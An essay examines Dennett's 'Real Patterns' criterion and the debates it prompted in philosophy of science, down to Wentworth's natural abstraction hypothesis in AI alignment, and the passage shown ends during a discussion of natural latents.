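# Dennett's "Real Patterns" and the natural abstraction hypothesis in AI

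## The 1991 paper: a pattern is real if it compresses and predicts

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett asks what makes high-level things real, such as a person's beliefs or a shape that travels across a computer screen, when a complete list of their parts doesn't include them. He answers that a pattern is real if some description of it takes fewer bits than copying out the data piece by piece, and that people rely on such patterns to predict what comes next. Philosophers of science have used and disputed the idea ever since. It also bears on two questions in artificial intelligence. One is whether different minds, human or artificial, settle on the same concepts, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes in his natural abstraction hypothesis. The other is whether the structures researchers find inside trained neural networks are really there or are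 only a convenient way of talking.

### Are beliefs real?

People routinely predict what others will do from their beliefs and desires. We expect a woman to take an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. It treats a system as having beliefs and desires, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and works out what it will do. (The design stance predicts from how a thing's parts are supposed to work, and the physical stance from the laws of physics.) The intentional stance takes little effort and is very reliable. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if a brick flies at his head, and nobody could get the same answer by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. Yet a list of the man's neurons and molecules would not include his beliefs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) complains that most philosophers allow only two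 verdicts on beliefs: "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees."

Dennett had earlier sought a middle position on whether beliefs are real by comparing them to centers of gravity, which are mathematical points where there need not be any particle. Peter Smith objected that centers of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are obviously real. Dennett replies with another example, the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is as precisely defined as a center of gravity but has no use. Physicists take centers of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces, and Dennett asks whether beliefs are good abstractions in the same way. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, finds this ambiguous. "Useful" may mean only that the predictions come out right, or it may mean that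 the abstraction fits a reality independent of the predictor. Only the second meaning would make Dennett a realist, and his concept of a pattern has to support it.

### Six frames and 900 bits

Dennett's test case is a set of six small pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row as ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on, making five black squares separated by white gaps. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also got some of the dots wrong in each frame. The share it got wrong, or noise ratio, is 25% for frame A, 10% for B, 25% for C, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F, according to the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008). The bars are nearly perfect in D, while only specks are visible in F.

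To decide whether bar code is really there, Dennett asks how many bits it takes to send a frame to someone else. The sender can always transmit the bit map, which lists every dot in order (dot one black, dot two white) and takes 900 bits for any frame, one per dot. Dennett takes his definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin: a series is random if nothing shorter than a verbatim copy will reproduce it or, more exactly, if the smallest program that prints it has about as many bits as the series itself. Any series that isn't random has a pattern, so a pattern is real if there is a description of the data "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it." Naming the frames and sending only a name, such as F, doesn't generally save bits, because a scheme with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long.

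Dennett's sample description of frame D gives the rule for bar code and then lists the exceptions by number, but he doesn't calculate how many bits such a list takes. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits. At 10% noise there are 90 exceptions, so the list alone takes about 900 bits, as many as the full bitmap. By this method, bar code would be real only in frame D, although Dennett takes the bars to be visible in frames A to E.

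A better code drops the addresses. The sender goes through the frame in order and reports, for each dot, whether it departs from bar code. When departures are rare, nearly all the reports are "no," and a good code packs long runs of "no" into a few bits. Information theory sets the limit. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, at random, the best code needs on average

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

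bits per dot, plus a short description of bar code itself. At 10% noise the two terms are 0.332 and 0.137. They add up to 0.469, and 900 times that is 422 bits.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Plain list of exceptions | Ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| A, C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 bits | 823 bits |
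| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

Both columns of bits leave out the description of bar code. Dennett says that describing F in terms of bar code would be only trivially longer than the bit map. That is true with the ideal code, but a description using the list would be much longer.

Frame E is a more marginal case than it looks. The saving is 77 bits, but the sender must use some of them to explain what bar code is, and 77 bits hold only nine letters of ordinary computer text. *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet* (2026), a physics paper that measures the complexity of images by compressing them, gives the standard result that the length of the shortest program is the same in every programming language up to an additive constant. That constant can determine whether a pattern counts as real in a frame of 900 dots, but not in a much larger one, because the saving grows with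 the number of dots while the description of bar code stays the same length. Dennett does call a frame a window on an indefinitely larger world of data, and his criterion is safest when read as applying to that larger world.

The larger window complicates the case of frame F, however. Dennett made his noise with a computer's pseudo-random number generator, which he describes in a footnote as a little subroutine with a very short description. If the program runs long enough, its whole output, including the noise, has a description far shorter than its bit map. Read literally, the criterion then implies a real pattern behind F, though Dennett also says that the phrase "indiscernible pattern" has a self-contradictory air. Brons (2019) recreated the frames for *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* using true random numbers, so his frame F has no such hidden order.

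No procedure finds the shortest description in every case. A compressor gives only an upper bound on its length, so compressing data proves that it contains a pattern, but failing to compress it doesn't rule one out. Patterns also come in degrees. The website Geometry Matters describes a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse that uses six 65 KB checkerboard images with increasing noise. They compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

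### Betting on the next dot

People often do not need an exact copy. They may want to know only that frame A is bar code with 25% noise, not which dots are wrong, or just that it is bar code. Chaitin's measure does not cover these cases because it requires exact reproduction. *Computational Mechanics*, a paper on pattern and prediction in physics, lists this requirement among the measure's difficulties. Dennett uses gambling to address these cases instead.

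Jones and Brown bet on dots they have not seen yet. Jones uses plain bar code at the noise level of frame E and expects to lose a third of his bets. Brown has found further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is much more complicated but fails only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that bar code is a mere appearance. Jones answers that if it were an illusion, he would be broke. With even odds and one-dollar stakes, Jones makes an average of 34 cents a bet and Brown makes 90, so Jones earns as much as Brown if his simpler rule lets him place about 2.6 bets for each of Brown's.

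For Dennett both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation the bettor can do. Evolution has fixed many such choices in animals. An insect-eating bird tracks single insects, while an anteater averages over a patch of ground with ants in it. Scientists make the same kind of choice whenever they use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, argues that whether a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact independent of any observer, but the observer's goals and limits determine which of the many compressions is worth having.

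The bets also require prediction, which compression alone does not provide. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, finds two criteria in Dennett's paper: economy of description and projectibility, meaning that a pattern supports better-than-chance predictions about unseen data. A pattern can meet the first without meeting the second, since a regularity that appears in a frame by chance will compress that frame but won't help anyone bet on the next dot. Dennett moves from one criterion to the other without arguing that they coincide, and later philosophers have tried to connect them properly.

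### The Game of Life

Bar code is a still picture, so Dennett uses the Game of Life as an example closer to a believer. The game, invented by John Horton Conway, is a grid of square cells that are each ON or OFF. At each tick, a cell with exactly two ON cells among its eight neighbors stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays ON, and every other cell turns or stays OFF. In a row of three ON cells, for example, the two end cells have one ON neighbor each and turn OFF. The middle cell has two and stays ON, and the cells directly above and below it have three and turn ON. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

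That rule is the entire physics of this world. There is no noise and nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies the rule to every cell can predict the future perfectly.

The glider is a group of five ON cells that reappears in the same shape every four ticks, one cell further down and to the right. Another configuration, the eater, destroys gliders. A bridge of ON cells forms between the two and dies of overcrowding at the next tick, removing part of each. The eater then recovers its shape, but the glider does not. Describing the grid in terms of gliders and eaters changes the list of what exists. Nothing moves at the level of cells, whereas a glider moves, stays the same glider while its cells change, and can cease to exist. This description also makes prediction much less work. An undisturbed glider will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right after 400 ticks, while getting that answer from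 the rule means applying it 400 times to every cell in the area. But the prediction holds only if nothing gets in the way, since stray debris can break a glider.

Gliders and eaters can also serve as parts of larger machines. A proof shows that a universal Turing machine, a device able to run any computer program, can be built in the Life world, with streams of gliders for its tape. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10^13 cells. At a millimeter per cell, the screen would be three kilometers across. Suppose the machine plays chess against itself. An observer who sees only dots must update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who works out which gliders stand for which symbols can predict the machine as a computer, without tracking the cells. An observer who also realizes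 that it is playing chess can take the intentional stance, look for White's best move, and predict from that which stream of gliders will come out next. Each step up saves an enormous amount of work but adds a way of being wrong. Treating the machine as a computer fails if debris wrecks it, and predicting the best move may also fail if the program plays bad chess.

Dennett thinks the savings are just as great with human beings. In Dennett (1994), *Get Real*, a reply to critics, he adds that a single successful prediction counts for little. One can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to, but the physical stance gives the same prediction just as easily. With people, the intentional stance gives a vast number of correct predictions, with some percentage of noise, and no easier method gives them. Dennett also holds that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means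 finding a cause. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the difference much better than its lettering does.

### Two readings of Ella

Jones and Brown return as interpreters of a woman called Ella. Each credits her with a set of beliefs and desires. The two sets agree in outline but differ in detail, because each man idealizes her in his own way and so dismisses different parts of her behavior as noise. Both predict her well over the long run. When they disagree, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown, with no regularity that either could use to improve his interpretation. The disagreements can be as grave as Brown predicting that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicting that she will not.

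If she does, Dennett says, it need not follow that Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones attributes his failure to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Events in the last seconds would no doubt favor Brown, but they involve details of design or physics that both men had agreed to ignore. So Dennett's indeterminacy means that two conflicting patterns can be equally real in the same data, with no further fact to decide between them. Some interpretations are still simply wrong, because they can be defended only with one absurd excuse after another.

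Dennett disagrees here with Donald Davidson, who otherwise shares most of his view. Both accept W. V. Quine's thesis that two different translations of a speaker can fit all the facts. Davidson finds the thesis harmless, because Fahrenheit and Celsius also give different numbers for the same temperature. But Jones and Brown place different bets, whereas switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze.

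The argument is weaker than its vivid example suggests. Ella is imaginary, and the two men tie only because Dennett stipulates that neither can learn from his record. If either could, a better scheme would beat both of theirs. Dennett grants that many real ties would break this way and claims only that some need not. He also says that a lasting tie is possible only if Jerry Fodor is wrong about what beliefs are.

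### Fodor, Churchland and Rorty

Fodor held that people think in an inner language, and that a belief is a formula in that language, written in the brain. On this view, we can learn about reality from a pattern in behavior only if the same pattern appears, with less noise, among structures in the brain. The six frames seem to support his view, since anyone who looked at Dennett's program would find perfect bars with noise added afterward.

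Dennett answers with a second set of frames, in which the black dots start out as five soft clusters. A slit three dots high is placed on the frame at random, again and again, and each time all the dots inside it take the majority color. Stray specks disappear and edges sharpen until the frame looks much like a bar code, although nobody drew any bars. Dennett and Paul Churchland suggest that language does this sharpening in human beings. Because words are discrete, reports of belief make the underlying states look more definite than they are. Brons makes a related point by distinguishing noise that spoils a clean signal, such as static, from noise that was there from the start, such as the hiss in a sound recording. Dennett's argument needs the second kind, because with beliefs the messy data come first and the clean pattern is an idealization.

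Dennett admits that none of this refutes Fodor. It shows that a well-defined pattern in behavior doesn't prove there is a well-defined mechanism behind it. Dennett does require some mechanism, and says in *Get Real* that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, but he doubts that the pattern must be repeated inside the head. Engel complains that Dennett never says how the intentional and physical levels are related. The complaint is fair, because the criterion can establish that behavior is ordered but not what produces the order.

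Churchland accepts that talk of beliefs predicts well, but expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that everyone will give up the old one. Dennett calls this a hunch. A description closer to the neurons will predict more of the noise, but it will also be closer to a bit map of the brain, and at some point it takes too much work to use. In *An Attempt to Introduce the Experimental Method of Reasoning into Moral Subjects*, a review of Dennett's collected essays, Shalizi adds that a more accurate successor ought to yield belief and desire as a decent approximation, given how well they already work.

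Dennett thinks Richard Rorty errs in the other direction, by making the pattern depend entirely on the observer. People who explain actions by beliefs and desires may simply be encouraging one another to see a pattern. But astrologers encourage one another too, and nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them to others. Prediction matters more than compression here, because an astrologer can fit almost any event to a pattern after it has happened.

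Dennett calls his position mild realism. At the end of the paper he declines to say whether it is realism or instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only tools for prediction. By 1994 he had stopped calling it instrumentalism.

### Would other minds find the same patterns?

Two passages in the paper support different views on this. In the first, Dennett imagines frame B written in hexadecimal, with each digit encoding four dots. The data are the same, but no human reader would notice the bars. He says creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that are invisible to us, and that those patterns "would be there all along." This suggests that the world contains far more real patterns than any one mind picks up, and that minds differ widely in which ones they pick up.

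Later in the paper, arguing against Fodor, Dennett describes regularities that persist because they are good design. If a rule of thought is one that a competent designer would choose, self-designing systems can be expected to "discover" it as they form their habits. They need not represent the rule anywhere, just as a bird's wing does not contain the principles of aerodynamics. This suggests that different minds will end up alike.

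The passages are consistent because the first is about which patterns a creature perceives and the second is about how it reasons, and two creatures could reason equally well about quite different objects. Good design may also narrow the choice of objects, but only as far as the creatures face the same task. Natural selection shaped both the insect-eating bird and the anteater, yet the bird perceives individual insects while the anteater perceives patches of ground. Dennett offers no measure of how similar two minds' tasks must be for them to perceive the same patterns.

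## How philosophers of science repaired, extended and attacked the criterion, 1993 to 2026

Dennett wrote about beliefs, but his examples were dots and cells, and anyone can apply the same test to other data. Philosophers of science began using it to decide what exists in general, including fluids, languages and chemical bonds. But in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), a reply to critics, Dennett described himself as shy about ultimate conclusions and agreed that physics was "none of my business."

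One of those critics, John Haugeland, nevertheless thought that Dennett had contributed to ontology, the study of what exists. Haugeland's "Pattern and Being" (1993) asks what makes the recognition of a pattern correct. If a pattern is simply whatever observers recognize, they can never be wrong. Haugeland answers that the standard comes from the larger pattern to which the recognized thing belongs. A carved horse is a knight because of the part it plays in a game of chess, and a bottle cap could play the same part.

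Don Ross's "Rainforest Realism" (2000) instead turns Dennett's test into a theory of existence. The title is a reply to Quine's ideal of a desert landscape containing only physical objects and sets of them. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, objects that Quine's desert leaves out almost everything scientists study, including most of physics, since few physicists work on the most fundamental things. He proposes that to be is to be a real pattern. He lists others who have taken up the idea, including Vanessa Seifert, who argues that a chemical bond is a real pattern in the charge density of electrons, and Ryan Nefdt, who argues that languages are real patterns in the behavior of their speakers.

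### Ladyman and Ross's definition

James Ladyman and Ross gave the theory its best-known form in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. As McAllister explains, they wanted to avoid two results that Dennett seems to accept. One is an explosion in the number of real patterns, and the other is that what is real depends on how much noise an observer will tolerate. Their definition sets three conditions, the last two of which they run together in one clause:

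1. The pattern is projectible.
2. A model of it carries information about some data in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map.
3. No physically possible device could project those data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

One thing projects another if one can compute the second from the first, as when an astronomer works out a planet's position next year from its position this year. The first condition requires the computation to work for many unobserved inputs. This excludes a regularity that appears in one frame by chance. Ladyman and Ross also meant it to exclude a machine that merely stores an answer ("given this input, print that output"). Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, doubt that it does, because one can join many inputs into a single long input and store a single long answer. They would require the projecting program to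 be very short.

Logical depth, a measure devised by Charles Bennett, is the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to print it. A million ones are shallow because their program is short and quick. A million random digits are shallow too, since their shortest program just copies them out. The first million digits of pi are deeper because their program, though short, has a lot of calculating to do. The condition on logical depth closes a loophole in Chaitin's measure, which counts the length of a program and ignores its running time, so that a description could pass as economical even if nobody could ever finish unpacking it. In the Game of Life, the rule and the starting grid already describe the whole future of the game in very few bits. Talk of gliders can hardly shorten that description, but it reduces the number of steps needed to work out what happens. Suñé and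 Martínez nevertheless find logical depth an unusual choice, and they restate the definition in terms of program length.

The third condition excludes patterns that add nothing. Without it, one could attach irrelevant detail to any real pattern and call the result another real pattern. The aim is to admit all and only the patterns that a complete reconstruction of the data requires. The words "physically possible" remove the human observer from the definition, since what matters is what a device could compute from any position that physics allows. McAllister objects that this uses current physics to decide what the world contains, which was the question to be answered. The objection would hardly trouble Ladyman and Ross, who never meant to do metaphysics without science.

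Suñé and Martínez show that the third condition fails to exclude patterns padded with junk. Suppose three random strings of 200 megabytes each are joined into one string, A, and the dataset is A written out twice, 1,200 megabytes in all. A is a real pattern in the dataset, because a program of about 54 bytes can print the dataset from A. The first of the three strings, A1, is also a real pattern, because having it cuts the further data needed to print the dataset from 600 megabytes to about 400. Now let Q be A1 with 200 megabytes of fresh random digits attached. Half of Q is junk, yet Q passes, because it carries information about the dataset and nothing as short as Q could reproduce the whole dataset and so make Q redundant.

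They repair the criterion by calling a pattern dispensable if a simpler one already carries all its information about the data. A1 makes Q dispensable. A pattern is then real if, for some dataset, it is informative and not dispensable. They admit that this leaves a gap, because writing any random string twice produces a "dataset" in which that string is a real pattern. They therefore require the data to come from the world, but leave it to others to say exactly what that means.

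McAllister reads the third condition as allowing only one real pattern per dataset. The megabyte example counts against this, since A and A1 both pass. The repaired definition also admits the patterns of both of Dennett's gamblers. Neither gambler's rule makes the other's dispensable, because Brown's is longer and Jones's carries less information. Both readings of Ella pass as well, since each gets some things right that the other misses. Ladyman and Ross wanted a single inventory that didn't depend on the observer, but their third condition, once repaired, still allows rival patterns even though it excludes the junk ones.

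### Is there a fluid in the box?

Ladyman and Ross apply the idea everywhere and recognize no bottom level. The philosopher of physics David Wallace uses it to relate one level to another. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace 2024) uses the example of a sealed box of fluid a few centimeters across. One theory describes about 10^24 atoms, with six numbers for the position and velocity of each. Another describes a continuous fluid by its density, pressure and temperature, which change according to the Navier-Stokes equation. The atomic theory doesn't include a fluid, which raises the question of whether there is one in the box.

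The fluid is continuous, while the atoms are points scattered through empty space, and physicists don't derive the fluid equation by adding up atoms. These are reasons not to identify the fluid with all the atoms taken together. Calling the fluid a useful fiction instead would make atoms fictions too, because they depend on quantum fields, which depend in turn on something nobody has yet worked out. Every object in every confirmed theory would then be unreal.

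From 2003 on, Wallace addressed the problem with a principle he named Dennett's Criterion. A large-scale object is a pattern in smaller things, and it is real if theories that include it are good at explaining and predicting. This version replaces bits with usefulness to science, and the fluid easily meets it. Wallace first used the principle for something much more controversial, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He argued that the worlds are patterns in the quantum state and exist in the same way as other large-scale objects.

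Wallace now thinks that real patterns are only part of the answer. It isn't clear to him what the word "real" adds, since physicists use fluid dynamics in the same way whether or not they call fluids real. He also sees no way to decide between different definitions of real patterns, such as his own and Ladyman and Ross's. He blames the assumption that a theory is a list of objects and properties that could be written out in words. Fluid theory doesn't fit that assumption, because one can treat density as basic and calculate mass from it, or do the reverse. These are different claims about what exists, but the mathematics is the same and physicists don't have to choose between them.

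So Wallace starts with the mathematics. The equations for the atoms contain a small set of quantities that obey the fluid equation to a good approximation, without any further information about the atoms. This is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Describing those quantities as a fluid is then partly a matter of convenience.

This approach works best where someone has derived the higher-level description from the lower-level one, as physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the behavior of atoms. Wallace acknowledges that the other sciences rely far more on ordinary language, and he offers only tentative suggestions about them. The approach helps least with beliefs, the case Dennett began with, because nobody has derived them from neurons.

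### Millhouse's criterion

In 2021, Tyler Millhouse proposed a criterion that looks at the system itself as well as its behavior. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. The pattern is well instantiated when a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system. An interpretation is a rule that translates states of the system into states of a model, so that a certain voltage stands for a 1, or a certain group of gliders for the white queen. With enough freedom in choosing the rule, one can interpret anything as anything. Somebody could pair the successive states of a warm brick with the moves of a chess game, but the rule would be a list as long as the game. A chess computer needs only a short rule to cover every move of every game it plays.

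Suppose two programs sort lists by different methods. Their outputs are identical, so a test based only on outputs can't show which method a machine is using. Millhouse's test can, because the interpretation has to match the steps in between. He concedes that Dennett could also separate the two by adding data, such as how long each sort takes, but Dennett gives no rule for when the data are rich enough. However, Millhouse's test can be applied only if we already have an accurate low-level description of the machine. "Short" is also a matter of degree, as it was for bar code.

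### Is there one best way to predict?

Dennett's indeterminacy requires two conflicting patterns that are equally good. A theorem in physics seems to rule this out. In *Computational Mechanics*, Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield prove that there is essentially only one way to predict a process as well as possible while using as little memory as possible.

A process here is a source that emits symbols one after another with fixed probabilities. Take every possible past, and put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The groups are called causal states. Imagine a source that never prints two black dots in a row and, after a white dot, prints black or white with equal chance. It has infinitely many pasts but only two causal states, because all that matters is whether the last dot was black or white. The average memory needed to keep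 track of the state is

H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the probability of each state. In the example a third of the dots are black, so H is 0.92 bits.

This measure separates pattern from noise in a way that Chaitin's doesn't. Random dots score highest on Chaitin's measure, the length of the shortest program that produces them, but they have a single causal state and need no memory. An endless strip of bar code, ten black dots and then ten white, has twenty causal states, one for each position in the cycle, and needs 4.3 bits of memory. If there is an endless past from which to work out the position, that figure is the same at 1% noise as at 33%. At 50% noise, the level in frame F, it drops to zero.

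The theorem has three parts. Knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. No other set of states that predicts equally well needs less memory. And any set that predicts as well with the same memory is identical to the set of causal states, except for pasts that have zero probability. A group containing two pasts with different forecasts would lose information, so another set can predict as well only by splitting the causal states, which takes more memory. Physicists still build on this work. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), for example, uses it to define patterns in rows of magnetic spins.

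In The Bactra Review, Shalizi reports the proof of uniqueness but declines to say what it implies for Quine or Dennett. The proof does remove one kind of indeterminacy, because two predictors that both do as well as the past allows must give the same probability to every future event. If Jones and Brown both predicted Ella that well, they couldn't disagree about her chance of suicide.

But Dennett never supposed that they were maximal predictors. Each man ignores part of what Ella does to keep his account of her simple, and the theorem doesn't apply to predictors like that. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect a series of machines between the crudest and the best, each the smallest for its level of accuracy, but they leave the shape of the series as an open question. It is easy to construct cases where two different machines tie in both size and accuracy. Suppose two lamps each have a 10% chance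 of switching on or off at each tick, independently of each other. Predicting both as well as possible takes two bits of memory. A gambler with one bit can follow either the left lamp or the right. The two choices are equally simple and equally accurate, but they lead to different bets.

A gambler with two bits would beat them both, and a maximal predictor of Ella would likewise do at least as well as Jones and Brown. *Prediction Processes*, a set of notes on forecasting, cites a theorem by Blackwell and Girshick that generalizes this. Whichever errors a gambler most wants to avoid, the best strategy needs only a summary that keeps everything relevant to the forecast, as causal states do. So if Jones and Brown had unlimited memory and capacity for calculation, they would have no reason to use different patterns. Dennett's tie depends on limits to both, which creatures like us always have.

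The probability that a maximal predictor would give is then a further fact, but it is a fact about what Ella will do and doesn't settle what she believes. Such a probability may not exist for a person. The theorem assumes that the statistics of the process never change, whereas people learn and grow old. It also assumes that the predictor knows the exact probabilities and uses only the past of the process itself.

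### McAllister's objection

In 2026 MIT Press published *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, edited by Millhouse, Steve Petersen and Ross, with chapters by Wallace, Ladyman and others. Millhouse says in a 2026 University of Arizona interview, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, that the book grew out of a conference he helped organize at the Santa Fe Institute in 2022. Dennett had intended to write a short response to each chapter, but he died before he could.

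In his chapter, McAllister attacks the idea of separating real patterns from bogus ones. He points out that any dataset is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Scientists use this fact to study different patterns in the same data. Measurements of the height of the sea contain an ellipsoid, with the equator about twenty kilometers higher than the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also contain broad hills and valleys caused by unevenness in the Earth's gravity, which put the sea around Iceland about 150 meters above the sea around Sri Lanka. Smaller patterns come from tides, currents and wind. Scientists studying any one of these patterns treat the others as noise. McAllister sees no objective way to decide where the list of patterns ends, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

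One of his arguments is that the compression test can pick the wrong pattern. Suppose a structure causes a pattern P, and P compresses the data from an experiment better than a bogus pattern Q, which nothing caused. In a second experiment, the same structure operates alongside different causes, chosen so that their noise brings the data close to Q. P is still present because its cause is, but Q now gives the shorter description of the data, so the test picks Q.

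The obvious reply to McAllister is that splitting data into a pattern and a remainder doesn't necessarily compress them. Take Dennett's frame B, which is bar code with 10% noise. Describing it as a random pattern plus corrections takes 900 bits for the pattern and another 900 for the corrections, twice as many as the bit map. A fine checkerboard takes few bits to describe, but it gets about half the dots wrong, so the corrections still take about 900 bits. With bar code they take 422. Gładziejewski uses the standard name for this sum, total description length, which is the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. (His worked example understates the total for patterns, since it counts one bit for each error and nothing for the error's location.) Nearly all of McAllister's infinitely many patterns leave a remainder that takes as many bits as the data, so they compress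 nothing.

McAllister says that the remainder is about as complex as the original data, because subtracting something regular from something irregular leaves something irregular. The remainder is irregular, but it can be much less so than the original data, as his own example shows. Subtracting the ellipsoid from the sea heights reduces differences of twenty kilometers to around 150 meters, which saves roughly seven bits per measurement. Suñé and Martínez had already raised a related doubt about his 2003 claim that empirical data can't be compressed. Ordinary file formats compress photographs and sound recordings without loss, and scientists use both as data.

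This reply deals only partly with the rearranged noise. If somebody arranges the other causes so that the data resemble Q, then Q really is in those data and now has a cause, namely the arrangement. McAllister ought to agree, because he argues later in the chapter that every component of a dataset has some cause. So the test hasn't misdescribed the second dataset. But it has failed to find P, whose cause is still at work, and a test for causes shouldn't miss one because others mask it. McAllister has shown that compression is a poor guide to which structures produced some data, but this doesn't refute Dennett's claim that a pattern is there in the data.

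The argument against projectibility is weaker. McAllister says that every pattern found in one dataset is also present in the next, at some level of noise. On his view, calling a pattern unprojectible means only that its noise level has risen, and any cutoff would be arbitrary. But Dennett's cutoff is chance, which isn't arbitrary. If a rule for predicting black and white dots is wrong half the time on new data, someone who bets on it at even odds will make nothing. *Computational Mechanics* uses the same cutoff. A set of states captures a pattern if knowing the state makes the next stretch of symbols less uncertain than it would be if the symbols were independent. This cutoff excludes some patterns, though it admits many that are barely useful, such as a rule that is right 50.1% of the time.

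McAllister also imagines a dataset containing every observation that science will ever make. He says that since nothing would be left to predict, the order in which people made the observations can't matter to what is real. That is true, but one can still fit a rule to half of the data and test it on the other half, which would distinguish bar code from a coincidence.

Ladyman's chapter suggests a better test for causes. He thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science because gliders show up in only one kind of data, whereas real objects show up in several. Physicists and chemists did not all accept atoms until quite different kinds of measurement agreed on how many there are in a given amount of a substance. McAllister mentions this kind of agreement, which he calls consilience, but leaves his criticism of it to earlier papers. Consilience is a good answer to the rearranged noise,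 because rigging one experiment to hide P and display Q does not rig the others.

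## Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis and what it adds to Dennett, 2020 to 2026

Ladyman requires a real object to appear in several kinds of data. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has stated a similar requirement mathematically. He wants to know whether an artificial mind would divide up the world as people do, and when we could count on it, rather than to settle what exists.

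### Three claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's research plan, splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

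In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 15), Wentworth illustrates abstractability with a water bottle. The bottle contains more than 10^23 particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation. He thinks noise wipes out most of the other information about the particles. Particles affect only their neighbors, so information about one region reaches another only through the particles in between. His "telephone theorem" shows that information can travel arbitrarily far only if it is perfectly preserved along the way. Critics pointed out in 2023 that the theorem concerns infinite distances, whereas people use abstractions across a room, and Wentworth agreed.

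The evidence for the three claims is uneven. In an early test of abstractability, Wentworth took a randomly wired network of variables and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. Three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts, captured the information each region contained about the other. But people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so the test provided no evidence about human-compatibility.

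Wentworth supports the other two claims by appealing to how babies learn words. A baby who has seen one or two apples can recognize others. A one-megabyte picture has eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and a learner open to every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about that many labeled examples. Babies must therefore start with a short list of candidate concepts. Wentworth thinks they get this list from patterns in the world. The argument shows that the list exists, but it could come from the human brain instead, in which case a machine built differently might not share it.

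If the hypothesis is true, alignment becomes easier. People care about trees, windows and other people, not about fluctuations in quantum fields, so an AI that serves human values needs those concepts or something that translates into them. Researchers could also expect to find familiar concepts inside a neural network. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the opposite case. If human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system, then giving the AI human values is impossible.

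### Did the idea come from Dennett?

Wentworth's starting point is very close to Dennett's. Biologists describe the bacterium E. coli as gathering information about sugar and swimming toward it, as if it had a goal, but their detailed models contain only chemical reactions. Wentworth told the AXRP podcast that he wanted a way to get from the reactions to the goal. Dennett accepts such descriptions because they predict well. Wentworth also expects mathematics to explain where they come from.

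The hypothesis resembles Dennett's view, but there is little evidence that he influenced it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which states the theory's central theorems, cites five works, including one by Quine but none by Dennett. Wentworth once discussed Dennett on the forum LessWrong, under *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, a transcript of Dennett's 2013 talk at Oxford. When another member asked for his reaction, Wentworth replied that evolution and software engineering both end up building things from reusable modules, but he didn't mention patterns.

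The best-documented connection is the philosopher Steve Petersen, who helped edit the 2026 volume on real patterns and wrote a chapter in it called "Abstractions by patterns." In 2024 he spoke on the same subject at a conference on AI alignment theory and gave another talk called "Abstraction for AI alignment." His curriculum vitae lists Wentworth as a reference. So at least one philosopher works on both subjects and knows Wentworth, but that doesn't make Dennett's paper a source of the hypothesis.

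### Natural latents

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observed data. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts of a system become independent once we know the latent. The second, redundancy, is that any one part is enough to work out the latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any two well-separated chunks of the gas give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, which is redundancy. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the atoms in one chunk by examining those in the other, which is mediation.

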